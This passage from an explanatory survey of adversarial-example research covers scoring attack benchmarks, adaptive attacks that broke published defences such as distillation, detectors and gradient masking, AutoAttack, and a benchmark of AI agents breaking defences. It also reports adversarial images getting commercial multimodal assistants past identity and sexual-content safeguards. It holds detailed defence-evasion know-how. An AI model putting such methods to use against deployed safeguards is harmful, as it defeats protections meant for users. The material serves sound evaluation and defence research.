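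Cinà and colleagues ran each fixed-budget attack ten times, doubling the budget after a failure and halving it after a success until they had a range to search. The ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so each gets about 100 steps.

The next stage needs a reference, because nobody knows the true smallest perturbations. For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest distance that any of the attacks found. They then compare the area under each attack's curve with the area under the reference curve:

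Local optimality = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − S_attack) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − S_reference)

Here ρ(0) is the model's accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the reference fools the model on every image. S is the area under a curve from 0 to ε₀. An attack that achieves nothing below ε₀ scores 0, and one whose curve follows the reference scores 1. Global optimality is the average of the local scores over all M models:

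Global optimality = (1/M) · Σ local optimality

In the last stage, they rank the attacks by global optimality, separately for each norm.

### Scoring the four images

The reference distances for the four images are 1, 1, 1 and 6, so ε₀ is 6. The model starts with 100% accuracy, so ρ(0) · ε₀ is also 6.

| | Area under the curve up to 6 | 6 minus the area | Local optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2.25 | 3.75 | 1.0 |
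| Attack B | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.8 |
| Reference | 2.25 | 3.75 | 1.0 |

Attack A scores 1.0 although it fails on the fourth image at budget 6. The calculation stops at ε₀, and below that budget the reference has not fooled the model on the fourth image either. The two curves differ only at 6, and a single point has no area. A would still score 1.0 if it needed a perturbation of 900 for that image or never succeeded on it. Cinà and colleagues are therefore not quite right to state that an attack scores 1 only if it finds the smallest perturbation for every image.

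The flaw matters little in a test with thousands of images, but a single very resistant image can still push all the scores towards 1 and cause attacks to be ranked by mean distance, which the curve was supposed to improve on. Each image adds to an attack's score the amount by which its distance falls short of ε₀. Suppose the test had a fifth image on which both attacks need a perturbation of 100. Then ε₀ rises to 100, and A and B both score 0.992. They tie because their mean distances are equal, and local optimality ranks attacks by mean distance once ε₀ is at least as large as every distance. The score still has two advantages over a plain mean: a failed search counts as ε₀ instead of infinity, and dividing by the reference makes it possible to average over models.

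### What AttackBench found

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the original authors' code. They report 815 experiments, but their breakdown by model and norm adds up to 650.

These selected results for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ show how much the attacks differed. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, PDPGD searches directly for the smallest perturbation, and DeepFool repeatedly moves the image towards an estimate of the nearest boundary. The last three rows use the weakest implementation of each attack.

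| Attack | Success with no limit on size | Global optimality | Passes | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 100% | 97.5% | 1,530 | 712 |
| PDPGD | 99.8% | 90.8% | 1,984 | 285 |
| FGSM | 97.6% | 62.9% | 60 | 8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 86.2% | 62.5% | 1,961 | 2,314 |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 46.8% | 257 | 64 |

An attack's success rate with no limit on perturbation size is a poor measure of its quality, but it works as a check for faults, since an attack that can change the image by any amount should always succeed eventually. One attack in the benchmark, from the Foolbox library, had a success rate of only 43% under ℓ∞.

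The Carlini-Wagner attack scores surprisingly low, given that surveys rate it far above FGSM. However, it normally takes far more steps than the cap of 2,000 passes allows, and it suits ℓ2 better than ℓ∞. Its score here is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform under a much higher cap.

An attack's implementation affected its score as much as the choice of attack did. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, APGD had a global optimality of 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used library. ART starts the attack from five random points by default, while the original code starts from one. The extra starts used up the allowed passes at the first few budgets, so the search ended before it reached smaller ones. The gap might shrink with a higher cap on passes.

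The original code sometimes scored lower than another version. On ImageNet, it scored 36.2% under ℓ2 and 39.1% under ℓ∞, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 95.9% and 97%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original used the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). This loss divides the correct class's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so multiplying all the logits by the same number doesn't change it.

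If a paper says only that a model withstood APGD, the test could therefore have been thorough or very poor. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a later summary by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), advises testers to check an attack's code before relying on it. A paper should at least name the library, its version and any settings that differ from the defaults.

Nearly all of the top-ranked attacks rescale the gradient, so that the length of a step doesn't depend on how steep the loss is, and all of them change their step size as they run. None of them reached 100%, so even the best attack missed some smaller perturbations that another attack found.

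### Is one attack best everywhere?

Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) studied the same question with a much larger collection of attacks in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*. They split eight known attacks into components and recombined them. The options were four losses, three ways of weighting the pixels, three norms, four optimisers (rules for turning gradients into steps), an optional random start, and an optional change of variables, which the Carlini-Wagner attack uses to keep pixel values within the valid range. These choices give 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, of which 568 were new.

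In tests on seven datasets, including phishing pages, network traffic and malware as well as images, no attack was the best at every budget.

On MNIST, they first ranked the attacks by the perturbation needed to bring a model's accuracy below 1%. Under ℓ2, the best new combination needed half the perturbation of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which ranked 69th out of 192. Under ℓ∞, the best known attack, APGD with the DLR loss, ranked 17th, but the top-ranked attack needed only 8% less perturbation. Testing with a familiar attack would therefore overstate a model's robustness much more under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞.

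The 1% threshold also made DeepFool and FAB, a related attack, count as complete failures because neither got accuracy below 1%, even though both cut it steeply with hardly any perturbation. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore turned to areas between curves, much as Cinà and colleagues did later. Sheatsley's reference is the lowest accuracy that any single attack reached at each budget. This is an easier standard than AttackBench's, which picks the best attack for each image. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the images, accuracy is 50% under Sheatsley's reference and zero under AttackBench's.

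The rankings changed with the norm, the data and the defence. The ranking of attacks on CIFAR-10 poorly predicted their ranking on any other dataset, but under ℓ∞ the ranking on MNIST was almost the same as on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. Training the MNIST model on adversarial examples changed the rankings most. Under ℓ2, the ten best attacks on the ordinary model had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on the defended model.

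The choice of loss seems to explain part of this. On defended CIFAR-10 models, attacks using cross-entropy beat otherwise identical ones using DLR in 96% of comparisons, compared with about half on undefended models. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that an attack works better when it uses the same loss the model was trained with. Their result also makes it less likely that the loss alone explains AdvLib's advantage on ImageNet, because AdvLib's version used DLR and did much better even though three of the four models were defended.

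A tester who picks the strongest attack from a published ranking should therefore check that the ranking used the same norm, similar data and a similarly defended model. Close matches will often be unavailable, so it is safer to run several different attacks.

### Combining attacks within a budget

Running every available attack at full length would take a lot of computation. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (*Adversarial Frontiers*, 2026) looked for the best way to divide a fixed number of passes among several smallest-perturbation attacks. They designed the combinations on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images for each model.

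Scionis and colleagues used a pool of seven attacks. Besides the ordinary run, an attack could aim at each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn, and most attacks could also restart from five random points. The researchers recorded how the distance shrank as each run used more passes, up to 1,000. A program then built the combination, starting with no attacks and repeatedly giving more passes to whichever run improved the average optimality most per extra pass. The researchers saved the combinations at totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image.

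The baseline was AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. The table shows the results on the 13 test models with 12,000 passes. The standard budgets are the perturbation sizes at which testers normally run AutoAttack, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞.

| Norm | Optimality as high as AutoAttack's or higher | Robust accuracy as low as AutoAttack's or lower, at the standard budget | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack's |
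|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 models | 10 models | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 models | 13 models | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 models | 5 models | 0.2 points higher |

Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack, so the combinations did clearly better under ℓ2 and slightly worse under ℓ∞, the norm that most papers use. The optimality scores somewhat favour the combinations, because the reference consists of the same attacks they use and excludes AutoAttack. Scionis and colleagues also had to estimate AutoAttack's curve by connecting its results at ten budgets. The single-budget comparison, however, favours AutoAttack, which was built for that purpose, while the combinations have to do well along the whole curve.

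The attacks also differ in how much computation they use. AutoAttack stops attacking an image as soon as it succeeds, so it used between 192 and 7,006 passes per image on the test models, depending on how robust they were. The largest combination always had more passes than that. But under ℓ2, the smallest combination, with 4,000 passes, matched or beat AutoAttack at the standard budget on all 13 models. On one ImageNet model, it lowered robust accuracy to 16.8%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack.

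Scionis and colleagues also used AutoAttack to rank the defences at a range of perturbation budgets. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models changed rank by at least five places between budgets. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models changed rank by at least two. This is a good reason to publish whole curves of robust accuracy against budget. The standard budget is less arbitrary than these figures suggest, though, because only one pair of models had curves that crossed above it under ℓ∞.

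Their attack combinations can save work when a tester wants to reject a weak defence. More passes can only lower a model's curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an older model's curve after 12,000, finishing the test on the new model cannot change the order. A better attack on the older model could still change it, so the result shows only which model did worse under these attacks, not which is more robust. All the attacks in the pool also depend on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that such attacks can fail against defences that hide or distort gradients.

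### What a cap on passes leaves out

Counting forward and backward passes equally is reasonable for a single model. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass when the attack needs the gradient for the image but not for the model's weights.

A pass through one model can take much more computing than a pass through another. *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that a backward pass through its defended model took 5.4 times as much computing as one through the adversarially trained models it used for comparison. A cap on the number of passes would therefore give an attacker over five times as much computing against that model. A cap on time, however, would let a defence look stronger just by being slow.

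Attacks can also differ in running time on the same model. In AttackBench, the Carlini-Wagner attack and PDPGD used almost the same number of passes on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, but the Carlini-Wagner attack took eight times as long. Under ℓ1 on ImageNet, APGD scored 98% and PDPGD 97.3%, but APGD took three times as long. Someone testing one model before release has time for the slower attack, but the extra 0.7 points are unlikely to justify the wait for someone who has to attack every image in every round of training.

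Sheatsley and colleagues included time in the budget itself:

Budget used = ‖δ‖ + θ · computing time

The weight θ represents how much the attacker cares about speed, and θ = 0 gives the usual measure, which ignores time. Under ℓ∞, the ranking of attacks on MNIST hardly changed as θ went from 0 to 2, but under ℓ0 the rankings with and without time had little in common. The formula makes the trade-off explicit, but there is no natural way to convert seconds into pixel values, and the sum changes on a faster computer. Reporting distance and time separately, along with the hardware, avoids having to choose a conversion rate.

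Tuning an attack also takes computation that a ranking can leave out. Cinà and colleagues mostly ran each attack with its default settings, so their results show what a tester would get by downloading the code, not what the method can achieve. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) made the loss, optimiser and step schedule of one smallest-perturbation attack adjustable and found smaller perturbations on 12 defended models. Searching for good settings also uses passes, which aren't counted if the cap applies only to the final run.

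The combined attacks have the same problem on a larger scale. One attack with all its restarts and target classes could take 15,000 passes per image on each of the 17 design models before the program had allocated anything. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their budget doesn't include this work. The omission matters little to testers who reuse the published combinations, since the work needs doing only once, but anyone comparing the computation needed to develop two attacks should include it.

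An attacker who can only submit inputs is limited mainly by the number of queries to the target, and computation on a substitute model may be a negligible constraint. But extra queries don't always help. *TransferBench* (Brau et al., 2025) tested attacks that build examples on several substitute models and then refine them by querying the target. Across 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the refinement brought little or no benefit over methods that made no such queries, contrary to earlier papers' claims.

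## How defences failed against attacks designed for them

An attack that tops a public ranking can fail against a new defence, because designers usually build a defence to stop the attacks they already know. The failure shows only that those attacks don't work. A real attacker can study the defence and change methods, so a tester has to do the same. Researchers call an attack designed with knowledge of a particular defence an adaptive attack.

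*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence has been completely specified, when the attacker may use anything about the defence that the threat model allows. If the designers later change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack. One working attack is enough to refute a defence, so its designers have to show that no permitted attack can succeed.

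*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that critics had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective by early 2025. In most of the cases below, adversarial examples already existed but the first attack failed to find them.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, introduced defensive distillation, the training method that had seemed to cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%. It has four steps:

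1. Train a network with a softmax that first divides every logit by a constant T, called the temperature.
2. Label each training image with the probabilities this network gives it.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on those labels, again dividing the logits by T.
4. Use the second network without the division.

The second network learns logits about T times as large as usual to make up for the division by T. When the division is removed after training, the softmax saturates and the gradient usually rounds to zero. Papernot and colleagues had noticed that the gradients shrank by a factor of 10³⁰ and thought this explained why the defence worked. The small gradients did explain why the attacks failed, but there were still adversarial examples close to the original inputs.

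Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, scaled the softmax inputs back down and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of handwritten digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The later Carlini-Wagner attack works directly on the softmax inputs, called logits, so it didn't need these changes, and it succeeded on every image.

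Papernot and colleagues had found that an attacker had to change about 800% more input features to fool one network after distillation. With a better attack, Carlini and Wagner needed to change an average of 19 pixels for a distilled digit classifier and 16 for an ordinary one. They conclude that distillation adds almost no value, which is slightly too harsh for CIFAR-10, where the average ℓ2 distance rose from 0.33 to 0.60. But a change of 0.60 spread evenly over the image alters each colour value by less than 3 levels out of 255.

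Dividing the logits by T made an older optimisation attack work again, but not FGSM, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain the difference.

### Ten ways of detecting adversarial examples

Other designers tried to detect adversarial examples and reject them, instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten such methods. They first used their ordinary ℓ2 attack, as an attacker unaware of the detector would, and then attacked the classifier and the detector together.

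One way to do this is to treat the detector's alarm as an extra class. Let Z(x) be the classifier's logits, and let D(x) be the detector's score, which is positive when it raises an alarm. The extra class gets the logit

(D(x) + 1) · max Z(x)

As long as the highest logit among the real classes is positive, the extra class has the highest logit overall exactly when the detector flags the input. The attacker can therefore run the usual attack on the combined model and target one of the real classes. The formula also keeps the combined logits on a similar scale, so the attack can balance fooling the model against keeping the change small.

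The table shows four of the detectors. The last two columns give the average ℓ2 size of a successful perturbation.

| Detector | Share caught when the attacker is unaware | Distance without detector | Distance for the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class trained on adversarial digits | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network trained to spot altered digits | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network reading the classifier's inner layers, CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 | 0.227 |
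| Dropout uncertainty, digits | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The first two detectors look excellent against attacks that ignore them, but an attacker who takes them into account needs to change the input only about a tenth more than with no detector. Although the third had caught 99% of examples from FGSM and another simple attack, its weakness showed even against an attack that wasn't adapted to it.

One detector relied on a peculiarity of the MNIST digits. It used principal component analysis, which describes each image by its position along a series of directions, starting with those in which the training images vary most. Adversarial digits had unusually large values along the last directions. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in MNIST but slightly positive after an attack. An attacker can avoid detection by not changing the image along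 those directions. On CIFAR-10, adversarial and normal images did not differ in this way.

Another defence blurred each image by averaging every block of three by three pixels, which undid 80% of the examples that barely succeeded under the ordinary attack. But blurring is equivalent to adding a layer at the front of the network. When Carlini and Wagner included that layer in their attack, they needed no larger changes to the images than before.

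The dropout detector came closest to withstanding the attacks. It runs the network about 30 times with different units switched off at random and rejects an image if the outputs vary too much. The extra-class attack failed, as the detector still caught 60% of its examples. Carlini and Wagner then took several fixed random versions of the network and searched for a perturbation that fooled all of them. This succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the perturbation had to be about five times as large as for the undefended network, but was still invisible. Stopping after the first adaptive attack would have made the detector look much stronger than it was.

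### Three ways of masking a gradient

Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access, but none had been proven to. Seven relied on gradient masking, where the gradient vanishes or misleads the attacker even though adversarial examples exist. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

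**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step that has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel of the four-pixel image to the nearest tenth before classifying it. A tiny change to a pixel leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and FGSM doesn't move the image at any budget. The attacker can instead compute the gradient as if the rounding weren't there. With ε = 0.16, this gives (0.64, 0.24, 0.66, 0.56), which rounds to (0.6, 0.2, 0.7, 0.6). The logits are then 2.0 for A and 2.6 for B, and the attack succeeds. Rounding raised the smallest successful ℓ∞ change on this image from 0.125 to just over 0.15, but someone who ran only the first attack might have concluded that no budget was enough.

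Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real defence to get its output, but computes the gradient with a smooth approximation in place of the step that has no useful gradient. They used BPDA on thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, about 8/255. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps from zero to one with ramps in the gradient computation, accuracy fell to 0%.

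**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that make random changes to the image or the network. A gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next. The remedy, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over many draws at every step:

∇E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

Here t is a random transformation and tᵢ is one of n draws. One defence randomly resized each ImageNet photograph and added a border in a random position. Its designers tested it against an attack that covered a small, fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed a wider attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image all ten times it was tested.

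**Exploding and vanishing gradients** arise when a defence runs a long loop before classifying the image. Computing a gradient through the loop is like computing it through an extremely deep network, and the result becomes too large or too small to use. The attacker can search over another variable, z, and build the image as x = h(z), choosing h so that the loop leaves every image of this form unchanged. The gradient then doesn't have to pass through the loop.

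Defence-GAN, the defence that broke only partly, uses such a loop to replace each digit with the closest one that an image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits that the generator itself could produce, so a perfect version of the defence would have left them unchanged and had 0% accuracy. The real loop's search is imperfect, which made many of these examples fail and explains the defence's remaining strength. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images.

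BPDA can also work against a defence that runs a long loop. PixelDefend moves an image towards one to which a generative model assigns a higher probability, and its designers thought it impractical to compute a gradient through the whole loop. They reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and BPDA cut this to 9%.

### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

After 2018, designers began to test their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defences had such a test in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and weakened every one. Existing tools were enough, and the designers had mostly chosen the wrong tool or used the right one badly.

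These results are for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255, except for the first, where the budget was 0.01:

| Defence | Problem with the first test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of deliberately diverse networks | PGD stopped after 10 steps | 48% | 0% |
| Ensemble using error-correcting codes | Repeated logarithms made the gradient unstable | 57% | under 5% |
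| k-winners-take-all | The gradient was valid only very close to each image | 13.1% | 0% |
| Max-Mahalanobis training loss | The attack's loss did not suit the model | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Mixup inference | The attack averaged finished perturbations, not gradients | 57% | 43.9% |
| Classifier with adversarially trained detectors | The loss rewarded fooling detectors that didn't matter | 30% | 11% |

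Existing methods were enough to break the diverse ensemble. Tripling the attack's step size cut the ensemble's accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 250 then lowered it to 10%, and starting from three random points lowered it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues eliminated the remaining 7% with an attack that starts from a badly distorted image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original.

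The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the others to zero. As its designers intended, tiny changes to the image then make the loss jump abruptly, so even 400 steps of PGD found adversarial examples only by chance. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, which smoothed out the jumps, and accuracy fell to zero.

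Averaging over noise had not been enough against another of the thirteen, a detector called "The Odds are Odd". It adds noise to an image and rejects the image if the logits shift in a suspicious way. Its designers had tried PGD with EOT, and the success rate stayed low because PGD makes the model unusually confident, which the detector notices. Examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack have the opposite fault: they lie so close to the boundary that noise changes their label. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary image of another class, x_t, and searched for a perturbation that reproduced its logits:

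minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖₂²

The detector caught only 17% of these examples when it used one source of noise. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged this new loss over the noise, the detector caught none, compared with the 71.4% its designers had reported. The strongest example against this detector was therefore one that looked normal in both confidence and perturbation size, rather than the one with the highest confidence or the smallest perturbation.

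Dividing the logits by a large constant, the fix used to attack defensive distillation, didn't work well against the Max-Mahalanobis defence either. This defence also produces very uneven logits, but the division lowered its accuracy only from 24% to 18%. The network classifies an image by finding the nearest of several fixed points, one for each class. Tramèr and colleagues lowered its accuracy to below 0.5% by moving the image directly towards the point for each wrong class in turn.

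Some researchers have concluded from such failures that adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, cannot be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) disputes this with a program that assembles attacks from reusable parts of earlier ones and tunes them to each defence. In tests on 24 defences, the program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten of them, and did about as well or better on the others. This shows that a program can do part of the work of designing an adaptive attack, but it is weaker evidence about defences whose attacks would need a part nobody has built yet.

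### Why adversarial training held up

Two of the nine defences from 2018 did not rely on masked gradients, and both were forms of adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues chooses the network's weights, θ, to solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ]

The inner part searches for the perturbation within the budget that most increases the loss on each training image, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, updates the network to classify the altered images correctly, and repeats this many times.

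Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for this defence on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 and could not disprove its designers' claims. Their gradient attacks succeeded on many images, which suggests that the gradients were still useful. The second version held up partly because its designers claimed only 16% accuracy at ε = 0.015, where the Mądry version exceeds 70%.

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change the model was trained on. Athalye and colleagues point out that training on ℓ∞ adversarial examples gives only limited robustness under other norms, and that the method was hard to scale to ImageNet.

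Adding another defence to adversarial training can make a network less robust. If the added defence masks the gradient, the attack used in training no longer finds the worst perturbations, so the network doesn't learn to resist them. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training appeared to reach 80% accuracy under attack, but BPDA cut this to 30%, well below adversarial training alone. The adversarially trained version of k-winners-take-all fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, fell from 50% to 32%, while the same network with adversarial training alone keeps over 40%.

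### Defences re-tested since 2024

The same problem also appears in recent work. A 2024 defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" feeds a network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. It had withstood several leading attacks, and its gradients seemed to make sense because perturbations aimed at a class looked like that class to a person. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the defence's randomness and its method of combining predictions caused severe gradient masking. Using standard adaptive techniques and a budget of 8/255, they reduced its accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

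Meaningful-looking gradients are therefore weak evidence that a defence is strong. Tramèr and colleagues cited them in 2020 as one of several reasons to trust their final figures for a defence. They can appear in networks that are mostly not robust as well as in moderately robust ones.

Critics of a defence can also make mistakes. A bug in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' report allowed perturbations ten times as large as the defence's limit. They corrected it, revised their claims, and added results from a separate evaluation by another group. Claims of a large break need the same checks as claims of a large improvement, starting with the size of the perturbations.

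A defence can also mask gradients without any obvious cause. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in models that add a small convolutional network in front of a classifier. Every part of these models is differentiable, and none is designed to disrupt gradients.

Defences against patches, which are printed patterns that an attacker places on an object, have a slightly better record. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven defences for systems that locate people in photographs. Adaptive attacks got past the existing defences to a substantial extent, but those with complex or random components were relatively robust. This result calls for caution, because complexity and randomness caused the first tests of many earlier defences to miss their weaknesses. The paper also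 found that the method best at locating patches was not the best at protecting the system, so a defence's detection score can't replace a test of the whole system.

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports the same mistake in research on privacy, where attackers try to reconstruct a model's training images. Defence designers changed the gradients that these attacks follow but kept testing with fixed attacks and settings.

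An attacker can fool some widely used products without an adaptive attack. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran ordinary PGD on publicly available image models and gave the resulting images to six commercial systems that answer questions about images, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In tests that disguised a person's identity or hid sexual content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%.

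### Can AI agents do the re-testing?

Adaptive attacks take expert time, and designers publish far more defences than critics can examine. AutoAdvExBench measures whether AI agents can carry out these attacks. A search of over 600,000 papers for defences with public code yielded 51 working implementations from 46 papers. The benchmark also includes 24 from a self-study course, which are real defences rewritten to be easy to analyse. The agent gets the code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images that stay within a fixed budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

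In the final version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their agents together broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. The best model on one set wasn't necessarily much better on the other:

| Agent's model | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| All agents together | 87% | 37% |

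The 63% of defences that survived may not be strong. In the benchmark's first version, earlier in 2025, Carlini and colleagues recorded where an agent using Claude Sonnet 3.7 got stuck. Of the 51 real defences, the agent got 31 running in a usable form and computed gradients for 22. A single FGSM step worked on 13, and a full PGD attack worked on 11. So in 20 of the 40 failures, the agent got stuck before it could begin an attack. None of the models tested could attack any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have. The agents also never found the right fix for a masked gradient.

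Breaking a defence in the benchmark also doesn't prove that the defence itself is weak, because the benchmark's builders may have used poor settings or a simplified version. These scores come from models of mid-2025 or earlier. Agents have since become much better at long programming tasks, so 37% probably understates what they can do now.

### What designers can fairly ask of a critic

Designers can fairly insist that critics keep to their threat model. Athalye and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues both used the norm and budget for which the designers had claimed robustness. For randomised defences, Athalye and colleagues let the attacker know the distribution of the random numbers but not the actual draws. Tramèr and colleagues also contacted all the designers before publication and offered them code or examples. The designers accepted that the attacks worked in every case but one, in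 which nobody replied.

Limits on an attack's computation are harder to justify. A cap on steps lets researchers compare attacks, but Athalye and colleagues argue that claims about a defence shouldn't rely on one, because being slow to attack doesn't make a model more robust. They also recommend using the result of the most successful attack on each image, as AttackBench's reference does.

Both the designer and the critic of a detector need to state its false-alarm rate, because a detector can catch nearly every attack by rejecting nearly everything. Carlini and Wagner suggest giving the share of adversarial examples caught when the detector rejects 1% of genuine images.

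A broken defence may still be useful against a weaker attacker. The designers of one set of image transformations told Athalye and colleagues that it might hold up better if the attacker did not know exactly how it rebuilt each image. This claim is reasonable but needs its own test, and keeping a few details secret often helps little. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the extra-class detector without access to its parameters, they trained their own copy on different data. Their examples still fooled the original detector 98% of the time, with perturbations only 4% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

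Tramèr and colleagues stress that they were judging how the defences had been tested, and that some of the techniques may improve robustness in another form. ME-Net gave them a reason to think so. When they removed its random preprocessing and attacked the classifier underneath, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, although it had never trained on adversarial examples. Training on damaged and reconstructed images seemed to have made the network slightly more robust, even though most of the protection its designers had reported was not real.

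## Checking whether a failed attack means a strong defence

When an attack fails on an image, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the search missed one. The robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Most of the defences that critics re-tested had looked strong because the original attacks searched poorly. To tell the two cases apart, a tester can run a standard set of different attacks, check that each one worked properly, adapt the attacks to the defence and, if the model allows it, prove a lower bound on robust accuracy.

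### Starting with AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack so that nobody would have to choose settings for each new defence. They blamed many poor tests on PGD's fixed step size, on the cross-entropy loss and on the habit of running only one kind of attack. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

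| Attack | How it searches | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Raises the loss within the budget, adjusting its own step size | 100 steps |
| APGD with targeted DLR | Searches the same way, but aims at nine likely wrong classes in turn | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Makes random changes and keeps those that help, using only the model's scores | 5,000 queries |

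APGD's first steps have size 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted region. At set checkpoints, the first after 22% of the steps, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it restarts from the best point found so far, so the search begins widely and becomes more local.

The DLR loss solves a different problem. On one CIFAR-10 model, Croce and Hein found that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss was zero for almost every pixel, because the logits were so large. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD work much better. Rescaling the logits doesn't change the DLR loss, so it avoids this problem.

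Each of the four attacks can fail badly alone. The table shows the robust accuracy that each one left on four defended CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Designers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| B | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| C | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |
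| k-winners-take-all | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

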